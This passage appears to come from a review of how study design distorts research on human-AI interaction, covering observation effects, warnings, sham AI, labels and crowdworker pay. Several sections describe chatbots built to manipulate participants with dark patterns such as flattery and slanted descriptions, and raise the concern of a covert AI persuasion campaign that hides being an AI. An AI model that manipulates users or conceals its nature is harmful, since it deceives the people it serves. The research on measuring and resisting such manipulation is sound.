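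Like other artifacts, an observation effect largely cancels out if it is equal in both arms of a trial. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both arms, although public health data indicated a decrease, and the researchers wondered whether the trial itself was responsible. If it was, the increase would have looked like an effect of the posters had there been no control arm. Reliance trials without a control arm have the same problem, because they have no way to subtract the extra care people take when they know researchers will score their answers.

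### When the observer is an AI

Participants in AI studies may also believe that a machine is observing them, either to learn from them or to judge them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested the effect of the first belief with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Participants from Prolific responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half of them supposedly from an AI and half from other people. One group learned that its choices would train an AI that it would meet in a later session, and saw a webcam icon in every round as a reminder.

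People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) but no more of the fair ones. They may have acted out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, tested this by adding a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group.

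Rejecting an unfair offer could cost participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. The webcam icon and its caption also made the training hard to forget, so a demand effect is possible. But observation alone cannot explain the difference, because the control group also knew that researchers were recording its choices. The groups differed in how they expected those recorded choices to be used.

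Later experiments suggest that the change is not calculated and that it outlasts the training. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them, but they still rejected unfair offers. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI continued to reject unfair offers at a higher rate when they came back to play again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers attribute this to habit, though a wish to be consistent with earlier choices could also explain it.

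No one has run the equivalent experiment on persuasion, but a participant who thinks her conversation will train the chatbot may refuse to concede a point because she doesn't want to reward a bad argument. Her resistance would be sincere, but it would disappear in a setting where she thought the chatbot was no longer being trained.

People also change how they present themselves when they think an AI is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applications for jobs or college places. In one study, participants described how they approached tasks. On a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, those who were told nothing about assessment averaged 5.42, those who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those who expected an AI averaged 5.85. Expecting an AI thus moved self-descriptions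 more than twice as far from the baseline as expecting a human did. Even the baseline group knew it was in a study, so its answers are not quite those of unobserved people.

The same shift appeared in another study where something was at stake: 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes of their own to gain entry to a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person.

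Goergen and colleagues traced the effect to a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. The difference between AI and human assessment disappeared when participants were asked to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and reversed when they were asked why an algorithm might value emotion and intuition. This resembles a demand effect, except that participants were guessing what the assessor wanted rather than what the researchers hoped to find. Telling participants in a persuasion trial that AI will score their reasoning could cause the same problem, because people trying to look analytical might be reluctant to admit that an emotional appeal had moved them.

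In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot's help. Some saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission. Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one from each group, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54.13% of the time.

That result looks very unlikely to be chance if the 1,999 comparisons are treated as independent, but they all concerned the same 41 texts by the same 21 writers, so a few unusual people could account for much of the difference. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and removing that person's texts reduced the figure to about 52%. Assignment was also not truly random, because Tabach alternated writers between the two groups by ID number, and unequal dropout left nine in one group and 12 in the other. The warned writers did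 spend longer on each task, averaging 693 seconds against 571, as one would expect if scrutiny makes people take more care, but the experiment is too small to establish that it does.

### What a warning does to persuasion

Ethics rules often require researchers to tell participants in advance that a study may involve deception. This warning gives participants a reason for suspicion that they would not have in ordinary life. A participant whose consent form mentions misleading information may look for it in everything the chatbot writes.

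Two experiments from September 2026 give the best available estimate of how much this matters. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, participants rated their views before and after talking with a model instructed to change them. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a short paragraph explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively, while the control group read no warning.

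In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the final score by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. A more specific warning, which also said which side the model would argue for, reduced it by 3.50 points, and the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance. A general warning about possible manipulation may therefore make people about as wary as a specific one.

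Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. If a trial warns everyone this strongly, it will find only about half of the effect that the same chatbot would have on people without a warning. Since the warning shrinks the effect by a proportion, the correction is a division, not a subtraction:

effect without a warning = measured effect ÷ (1 − proportion removed by the warning)

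An effect of 4 points measured with a warning would then correspond to 4 ÷ 0.519 = 7.7 points without one, with a range of 6.3 to 9.9 points across the confidence interval.

This correction is rougher than the interval suggests. When the researchers pooled the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.06 points, which is about a quarter of the 8.42-point average attitude change without a warning, rather than a half. The two methods weight the topics differently, and attitude change varied greatly between topics. If a warning removes only a quarter of the effect, a measured effect of 4 points corresponds to about 5.3 points without a warning.

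The experiments may also understate the warning's effect. The model usually argued against a participant's initial view, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. Suppose that ratings move by 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one, and that 2 points of each come from this tendency. The warning then appears to reduce persuasion by half, but the true reduction is two-thirds, from 6 points to 2. The experiments had no arm with a neutral conversation, so they could not measure how much ratings move without persuasion.

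It is also unclear how much of the reduction was real resistance. Some participants may have reported less change because they took the warning as a sign that the researchers would approve of resistance. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that participants were not simply giving every answer that a critic of AI would like. But they could still have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted on the one measure that the warning was obviously about.

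A line in a consent form would probably have less effect than these warnings. Participants in the experiments read a whole paragraph about AI persuasion shortly before the conversation. People often skim consent forms, and a general statement about deception may not make them think of the chatbot. For most trials, the measured reduction is therefore more plausible as an upper limit than as a typical value.

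Whether a warning counts as an artifact depends on the situation the trial is meant to represent. If a company plans to show its users a similar warning, a trial that includes one gives the more relevant result. If the concern is a covert campaign, whose targets receive no warning, a trial that includes one will underestimate the danger.

### Asking people to flag manipulation

Some studies ask participants to report manipulation when they see it, which warns them that there may be some to find. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that monitors a conversation and barks when it detects a "dark pattern", a tactic that steers people against their interests, such as flattery or a slanted description. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that used such tactics in 10 of its 28 messages. After each of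 these messages, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

| Arm (30 people each) | Followed the suggestion | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

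Only the dismissable alert reduced compliance significantly compared with no intervention. But participants in every arm, including the one without an intervention, could click a small flag beside any message they thought contained a dark pattern. The 71.7% compliance rate therefore comes from people who had a reason to be suspicious. No arm lacked the flag, so we can't tell how much higher the rate would have been without it.

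The flag may have alerted many participants even though 80% never used it on a manipulative message. In the experiment, the dismissable alert reduced compliance by 18 percentage points with almost no increase in flagging, so people can evidently become more cautious without clicking anything. The low flagging rate is also poor evidence that people failed to notice the manipulation. Some may have noticed it and not bothered to report it, and participants without a briefing may not have known what counted as a dark pattern.

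The compliance rate also does not measure how far the chatbot manipulated anyone, because some participants would have accepted its suggestions without the flattery or slanted wording. In one task, the chatbot favoured a hotel that had lower ratings and cost more than its rival. Half of the participants who received no intervention chose it, compared with 13% of those who received dismissable alerts. This shows that alerts can change decisions, but the researchers would have needed another group that read neutral descriptions of both hotels to find out how many people the slanted description had won over.

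### Deception and suspicion between studies

Crowdworkers often take part in one study after another, and some of those studies deceive them, so participants may arrive suspicious. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) describes how two disciplines treat deception differently. Experimental economists have a norm against lying to participants, and those who break it should not expect to publish their work. Psychologists consider deception acceptable, and sometimes necessary, if an ethics process approves it and participants learn the truth afterwards.

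Economists object to deceiving participants partly because it damages the study itself. People who suspect a trick behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, participants heard a group give obviously wrong answers, and those who believed the experimenters were deceiving them were less likely to go along with the group. Economists also object that deception harms other researchers, because a participant who discovers one lie will be less trusting in the next study, even if its researchers are honest.

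Psychologists can answer that some questions are impossible to study without deception. If a researcher tells people that a chatbot has a covert goal, the goal is no longer covert. The Google DeepMind experiments needed participants to treat fictitious funds and food supplements as real choices. Deception also gives researchers control. Collins cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues of advice about low-carbohydrate meals, in which the "AI" was a set of prepared answers. The researchers used these instead of training a model so that they could choose how often the "AI" would be wrong, and in what way.

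Controlling what participants believe about an AI can change what a study measures. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, participants were told that an AI was 85% accurate and practised on examples chosen to match that figure. The predictions they saw later were right only 58.3% of the time. Collins objects that people who followed this AI had good reason to trust it. The experiment may show how people respond to a false statement about accuracy. That is a real risk, but it is different from a bias in how people use advice.

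The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. Economists mainly ban false statements and are more tolerant of omissions. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, which is an omission. Inventing an investment fund is closer to a false statement. Researchers who study AI manipulation can avoid some false statements now that working language models are easy to obtain, but testing harmful advice without harming participants will still usually require some pretence.

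How much suspicion carries over between studies is unknown. Collins raises the problem but does not measure it, and says he does not know the answers. As an illustration, if 20% of participants suspect deception and the chatbot influences them half as much as it influences everyone else, the average effect falls by only 10%. If 80% are suspicious, it falls by 40%, close to the reduction from an explicit warning. The problem is hard to avoid because researchers owe deceived participants an explanation, and that explanation teaches them to expect deception next time.

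### The direction of the bias

Warnings, flagging tasks and suspicion all tend to make studies underestimate how much AI would manipulate people who were not on guard. The effect of observation alone is less predictable. Being watched can make people check advice more carefully, which reduces overreliance, but it can also make them read a persuasive message they would otherwise have ignored.

The research setting may even lower people's guard. Orne's participants did unpleasant tasks because an experimenter asked them to, and participants in AI studies may similarly assume that a university would not let a chatbot give them dangerous advice. If they follow a bad recommendation for this reason, they are trusting the researchers as much as the AI, so the study would overstate the AI's own influence. No experiment has compared the size of this effect with that of a warning, and there is no reason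 to expect the two to cancel out.

A warning can also make it harder to detect differences between models. Suppose one model shifts opinion by 8 points and another by 6, and a warning halves both effects. The ranking is unchanged, but the difference shrinks from 2 points to 1. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many participants, so a trial that would have been large enough without the warning may now be too small.

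A developer can place more weight on a positive result from a trial with warnings than on a negative one. A chatbot that changes the decisions of people who have just read that it may manipulate them would probably affect unwarned people at least as much. If the trial finds no effect, that may be because participants were warned.

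## Beliefs about AI that change how people behave with it

An expectation effect is a change in experience or performance caused by what a person believes about a system, regardless of what the system does. In medicine it is known as the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill eases the pain of a patient who believes it is a painkiller. Likewise, someone who believes that an AI is helping her may try harder, feel surer of her answers or stop checking them. She would do so even with no researcher involved, whereas a demand effect requires a guess about what the researchers expect.

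Wanting to please the researchers and trusting the technology can look the same in the data. In the Copenhagen keyboard experiment, neither the typing scores nor the ratings could distinguish between them.

Researchers could separate these motives by changing what participants think the team wants while keeping the keyboard's description the same. If the gain disappears when participants read that the team hopes to show people type just as well on an ordinary keyboard, demand is the more likely cause. Researchers could also have participants choose a keyboard later for a private task that pays for accuracy, since someone who only wanted to please the team would have little reason to pick the same keyboard again.

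### Experiments with AI that does nothing

The most direct way to measure an expectation effect is to give people a sham AI, which has a convincing description and no function. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, did this with puzzles in which people rearranged letters into words. They recruited 369 people for the first experiment and analysed 255; most of those excluded had misunderstood the instructions. They told one group that it would get no assistance, another that the puzzles would become easier or harder depending on people's mistakes, and a third that an AI would choose puzzles by reading heart rate and emotion from a webcam. In fact, everyone solved the same 20 puzzles in random order.

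People who thought the puzzles responded to their mistakes expected to do better than the control group, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story did not significantly raise expectations. Performance hardly differed. The control group solved 70.6% of the puzzles, the mistake-based group 71.1% and the webcam group 67.6%.

For the second experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with a supposed webcam AI, which did not exist, and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but solved about 24 each time (61.2% and 60.8%). Afterwards, they still rated their performance as better with the AI. Researchers relying on ratings alone would therefore have reported an improvement that did not occur.

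Predictions for the AI round were about right, but predictions for the round without AI were too low. The sham may therefore have made people pessimistic about working alone more than it made them overconfident about working with AI. This matters for ordinary trials, where control participants often know that others are getting an AI and may be discouraged by missing out.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected a larger advantage from the AI did somewhat better with it (a correlation of 0.28). They interpret this as a sign that expectations can affect performance. But they did not randomly assign how much each person expected, so practice could explain the pattern. People who felt themselves improving may have both expected more and solved more in their second round.

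*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) also found higher expectations without better performance. In the experiment, 28 students used an ordinary mouse to click on targets of varying size and distance. In two of three rounds, they wrongly believed that AI was improving the cursor's movement, either by predicting it or by using signals from a sensor under their other hand. Their expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale in both AI rounds. Throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 5.54 bits per second without the supposed AI and 5.57 and 5.60 with it. Ratings of workload and usability did not improve significantly either, although many students said in interviews that the predictive mouse felt smoother or faster. The sample was only large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so the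 experiment could have missed a small gain in performance.

### A small gain in performance

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find such a gain in a task with hundreds of quick decisions. A letter appeared for about 50 milliseconds before a scribble covered it, and participants pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. Each of the 64 participants included in the study made 200 decisions with an AI supposedly adjusting the pace to their stress and 200 with it supposedly switched off, though neither condition used any AI.

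Half of the participants read that the system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. The other half read that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and increased stress. The negative description was meant to produce a nocebo effect, in which low expectations make people do worse, but both groups expected the AI to help. Participants estimated their scores before and after the task, and these estimates averaged 142 out of 200 with the AI on and 130 with it off.

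The real difference was much smaller. After excluding six people who had not done the task properly, Kloft and colleagues found average response times of 604 milliseconds with the AI on and 611 with it off. Accuracy was 90.1% with the AI on and 89.4% with it off. That is a difference of about one and a half correct answers in 200, compared with the 12 or 13 that participants estimated.

Faster responses alone would not have shown better performance, because people can always speed up by guessing sooner. Kloft and colleagues therefore fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the noisy build-up of evidence until it reaches a boundary for one answer or the other. The model has three main quantities:

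- The drift rate is how quickly evidence builds up. A higher rate makes answers both faster and more accurate.
- The boundary separation is how much evidence a person requires before answering. A wider separation makes answers slower and more accurate.
- The non-decision time covers seeing the letter and pressing the key. A shorter time makes answers faster without changing accuracy.

The drift rate was higher and the boundaries were slightly wider when the sham AI was on. People apparently took in information faster and required slightly more of it before they answered. Greater confidence or better concentration could produce this pattern, but the model's results don't show which did.

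Kloft and colleagues argue that demand effects cannot explain their result, because people trying to confirm the negative description would have done worse with the AI on. But participants who read about a system's past failures may still have assumed that the team testing it wanted it to work. The study also had no group that was never told about an AI, so part of the difference may come from people trying less hard when they saw that the AI was off.

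Inattention explains some of the failure of the negative description. Kloft and colleagues gave it to 90 more people online and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half had lower expectations than the rest and did not predict more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster with it. The online study measured only expectations, so it did not test whether the small gain in performance would recur.

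Research outside AI is similarly mixed. According to *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, telling people that a tone would help or harm their thinking changed how well they thought they had performed, but not their actual performance. In another experiment, however, students scored higher on a knowledge test when they believed the answers were being flashed subliminally. Expectations can evidently raise objective scores, but they change people's ratings of themselves more reliably.

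### Separating an AI's help from belief in it

Trials that compare people with and without AI usually change two things at once, because the treatment arm gets a working system and also knows that it has one. A third arm with a sham AI can separate them. In this invented example, a system works in the background to make difficult questions easier to read:

| Arm | Believes AI is helping | Gets real help | Correct answers |
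|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | No | 60% |
| Sham AI | Yes | No | 64% |
| Real AI | Yes | Yes | 72% |

A trial without the sham arm would report that AI adds 12 points. With it, researchers can divide the total:

effect of belief = sham AI − no AI = 64 − 60 = 4 points

effect of the system = real AI − sham AI = 72 − 64 = 8 points

The second figure is the system's effect on people who believe in it, which may differ from its effect on people who don't know it is there. Suppose a fourth group gets the real help without being told and scores 65%. The system then adds 5 points for people who are unaware of it and 8 for believers, perhaps because believers pay more attention to what it changes. *The Role of Expectation and Beliefs*, which covers research on brain stimulation, describes a similar case. In an experiment by Rabipour and colleagues, the effect of telling people that stimulation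 worked, or didn't, depended on whether the stimulation was real.

Reliance trials are harder to fit into this design. A background system can be inactive without anyone noticing, but an adviser has to give advice, and random advice would itself do harm. Researchers can instead give everyone the same advice and vary only how they describe it. von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Leffrang and Mueller, in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how much they followed its advice.

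Belief can affect decisions even when there is no advice to follow. Kloft and colleagues describe an experiment by Villa and others in which people with high expectations of a sham AI took more risks. In a trial of a real system, researchers could easily wrongly attribute that extra risk-taking to the system's output.

### Describing the same message as AI or human

Persuasion studies can test how beliefs about AI affect persuasion by changing a message's label but not its text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, and attributed it to an expert AI, a human policy expert or no one. The messages shifted support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The shift was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human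 label, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval still allows for a reduction of up to 2.9 points, or about 30% of the average effect.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with conversations. A chatbot argued against conspiracy theories and other poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people, who were told they were talking to either an AI or an "expert". The description made no significant difference. But in later comments, only 45% of those assigned the expert clearly described their partner as human, and 21% suspected an AI, so this was a weak test of how people respond when they are sure they are talking to a person.

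Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed. The same model wrote the replies in both arms, in the same human-like style. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by 12.9 among those who thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to feel less threatened by a machine, but participants rated the AI as less neutral and more threatening.

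Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people from the human-label arm who doubted that their partner was human, which left 182. Nobody in the AI arm was screened this way, so the exclusions may have left the human-label arm with more trusting people. If the 87 had not changed their minds, including them would reduce that arm's average to 8.8 points, only slightly above the AI arm's. The human partners also came with backstories, such as a journalist learning to discuss complicated topics, which may have made them seem especially neutral. The label's true effect is therefore probably smaller than reported.

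Labelling a chatbot that people already recognise as one has little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. It shifted opinion by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of participants in every arm knew that it was an AI, so the label added almost no information. The experiment therefore does not measure how much more persuasive the chatbot would have been if people had thought it was human. When participants also saw its persuasive goal and instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points, a reduction close to the 48% found in the earlier experiments on warnings.

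Beliefs about an AI's motives may matter more than knowing that it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest version of this message made the chatbot 28% less effective at correcting economic misconceptions. In the transcripts, these participants wrote more and argued back more, so the message affected the conversation as well as the final rating. As with warnings, demand effects could still explain some of this resistance.

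Labels have clearer effects on images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims they implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. This response is reasonable because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, whereas an argument can be sound regardless of who wrote it. The effect of labels on persuasive arguments is therefore a poor guide to their effect on fabricated evidence.

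For AI safety, the greatest concern is a system that hides the fact that it is an AI. If people resist an AI more when they recognise it as one, as Ballot and colleagues found, a trial that openly identifies its chatbot will underestimate how persuasive a covert campaign would be. The other experiments suggest that this error is small for arguments about policies on which few people have strong views.

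### When an expectation belongs in the result

Removing expectations from a study is not always desirable, because real users have them too. In experiments by Kloft and colleagues, participants expected AI to help even after reading that it would do harm, and many attributed this to their general trust in AI. They had that trust before the study and would presumably have it when using a product. If a hospital wants to know how its doctors will perform with a new system that they know uses AI, the doctors' confidence in AI is part of the effect the hospital should measure.

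A participant's expectation about an AI is an artifact if the study creates it, or makes it stronger or weaker than it would be in real use. A researcher who introduces an ordinary chatbot as a breakthrough creates an expectation that users won't have. Kloft and colleagues suggest hiding an AI's involvement as one way to avoid biasing participants. If the real product will carry an AI label, though, this can distort a forecast of users' behavior in the other direction, because it removes expectations that the label would create.

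Whether to subtract the effect of an expectation also depends on the claim. In the three-arm example, a developer can claim that the system itself improves people's accuracy by 8 points. A forecast of what will happen when an organisation introduces the system can use all 12, provided that the staff share the participants' expectations and that those expectations last. They may change as people learn how often the system is right, or as public opinion of AI changes. The 4 points that came from belief could then shrink or grow without any change to the system, so even a forecaster who wants the total has a reason to measure the two parts separately.

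## Pay, stakes and effort among crowdworkers

Crowdworkers may accept an AI's advice because they trust it, but they also have a financial reason to accept it if doing so saves time. Researchers post each study on a platform with its pay and expected length, and workers choose which ones to take. The pay is usually fixed, so workers who do many studies a day earn more per hour by finishing each one sooner. Researchers then approve or reject each submission, and many admit only workers with high approval ratings. This gives workers a good reason to avoid looking careless but much less reason to answer correctly, because researchers seldom reject submissions for honest mistakes.

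*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed crowdworker pay in 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions published up to November 2023. Only 52 mentioned a bonus. Some bonuses rewarded luck or completing a survey, while others depended on performance. One study paid $1 plus $5 for accuracy above 65%, and another added 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Most papers did not explain how the amounts were chosen, and eight did not mention pay.

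Only 12 of the papers discussed how pay might have affected their results, and only five discussed what the researchers had told participants about it. In one of these five, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone. Participants' behaviour depends on the payment they expect, and readers of most of these papers cannot tell what that was.

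### When accepting advice is the sensible choice

Suppose a worker could earn £9 an hour, or 15p a minute, on other studies. An AI's answers are right 70% of the time. If she spends a minute checking one, her chance of answering correctly rises to 85%, and each correct answer earns a 10p bonus.

gain from checking = (0.85 − 0.70) × 10p = 1.5p

cost of checking = 1 minute × 15p = 15p

Suppose a crowdworker values her time at 15p a minute and earns a 10p bonus for each correct answer. If a minute of checking raises her chance of being correct by 15 percentage points, it earns her 1.5p on average, so she loses 13.5p each time she checks. The bonus would have to exceed £1 per question before checking paid, and with fixed pay it never would. An accountant whose mistake would cost £100 should spend the same minute checking, because it saves £15 on average.

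Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a general version of this calculation. A person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. Correct answers earn a reward, wrong ones incur a penalty, and solving takes effort. Someone who wants the best payoff accepts the advice when

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − cost of effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

In the worker's case, the last term is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5, so the right-hand side is below zero and she should accept the advice however poor it is. Higher stakes shrink this term, but it disappears only if thinking takes no time or effort. So even a perfectly informed and rational person will sometimes accept advice that is worse than her own judgement. A study that counts this as overreliance may be measuring a sensible response to its payment rules.

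### Whether low stakes explain overreliance

Someone who thinks that overreliance in studies is an artifact of low stakes has to accept four premises:

1. Participants gain little from being right.
2. They would put in more effort if they had more to gain.
3. With more effort, they would reject more of the AI's wrong answers.
4. People who use AI outside studies have more to gain from being right.

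The review of incentives supports the first premise for many studies. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested the second and third premises with an invented disease. Prolific workers looked at 40 images of creatures made of blocks and had to diagnose those with at least two symptoms, once alone and once with suggestions from an AI that was correct on 28 of the 40. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would start to lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus below 90%.

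Johnson predicted that raised stakes would make people more accurate, less likely to follow wrong advice, slower and less trusting of the AI. The analysis included 52 of the 60 people recruited. Only the prediction about time held. The raised-stakes group took longer over its decisions with the AI, but it was no more accurate and followed wrong advice more often. Median trust was the same in both groups. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed, but in the raised-stakes group extra time made almost no difference.

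The experiment is small, and it may not have changed the stakes much. Both groups rated the importance of the diagnosis at a median of 5 out of 5, and some people may have thought they couldn't reach 90% accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that higher stakes increase overreliance, but it counts against the idea that extra effort reliably prevents it.

Much larger sums produced a similar result in research without AI. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi six kinds of problem that people often get wrong. Some could earn a bonus of $130, more than a typical student's monthly income, and others could earn $1.30. The larger bonus increased response times by about 40%, but significantly improved performance on only one kind of problem, puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. People took no longer with ordinary laboratory pay than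 with no bonus. More effort evidently helps people who can solve a problem but haven't thought about it enough, and does little for those who don't know how.

A fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) shows how AI advice can cancel the benefit of effort. Participants judged sentences written by Google's Gemini, either alone or with an AI fact-checker's verdict and reasoning. Some could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy. On sentences the fact-checker had misjudged, this bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. It did not significantly reduce overreliance among people who saw the AI's advice. Average accuracy was only around 70%, so many participants may have given up on the bonus.

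The largest test of pay gives more support to the low-stakes argument. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose these questions because the AI they used nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among people who could consult the AI, these incentives reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%. People without the AI got about 28% right, with or without the incentives. The incentives therefore reversed about a third of the loss in accuracy caused by the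 bad advice.

Participants could also decline to answer. Without payments, they declined 32% of the time when no AI was available and 2% of the time when it was. With payments, they declined 41% and 8% of the time. The payment rule helps explain why so few people declined when they had the AI. If a correct answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, people can expect to gain by answering whenever they think their answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Someone who believes the AI is usually correct should therefore answer whether the stakes are 10 cents or $10. Higher pay gives people a reason to think harder, but it doesn't tell them how often the AI is wrong.

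Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 450 Prolific workers reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that sometimes gave a confident wrong answer. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and was told after each puzzle whether the answer was right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

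Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the money. They also used the only kind of puzzle on which very high stakes had helped in Nairobi. Participants who received both pay and feedback still followed most of the wrong advice.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested their model by changing what the bonus rewarded. They gave 180 Prolific workers five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. An AI suggested an answer for each image, and participants either accepted it or moved to another screen to choose for themselves. The maximum bonus was £1.80 in every arm.

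| Arm (60 people each) | Pay for a correct answer | Extra for solving it alone | Advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6p | None | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p, if the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses reduced acceptance by more than half but barely changed accuracy. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant. But the gain from the targeted bonus is only 0.09 standard deviations, and a trial would normally need nearly 2,000 people per arm to detect an effect that small. The targeted bonus may have been more useful on the images where people tended to do better than the AI. It raised accuracy on those images from 49.9% to 57.3%, although with 60 people per arm this estimate is also uncertain.

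The fall in acceptance overstates how much more independently people decided. People chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 17.3% of the time in the standard arm and 45.4% with the fixed bonus. Some of them may have reached the same answer themselves, but others wrote that they had "solved" images only to collect the extra money. A payment rule can greatly change a study's reliance rate while barely changing the quality of decisions, so reliance rates from studies with different payment rules are not directly comparable.

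The fourth premise, that people have more to gain outside studies, is true of only some uses of AI. Someone asking a chatbot where to invest her savings has far more to lose than a crowdworker, but someone using it to settle a pub argument does not. Holstein and colleagues point out that doctors, lawyers and content moderators often have large caseloads and little time, and that their pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement. A study of such work should reproduce this weak reward for checking, because it is a feature of the work and not an artifact.

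Low stakes therefore probably make experiments overstate overreliance in situations where users would suffer the consequences of a mistake themselves. The experiments give no reason to think that low stakes explain most of the overreliance, but none of them tested AI advice when participants could lose as much as their savings.

### Unmotivated human persuaders

Low motivation can also distort comparisons between AI and people. If human persuaders earn the same whether or not they change anyone's mind, an AI may beat them because the humans are not trying. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by paying both sides for success.

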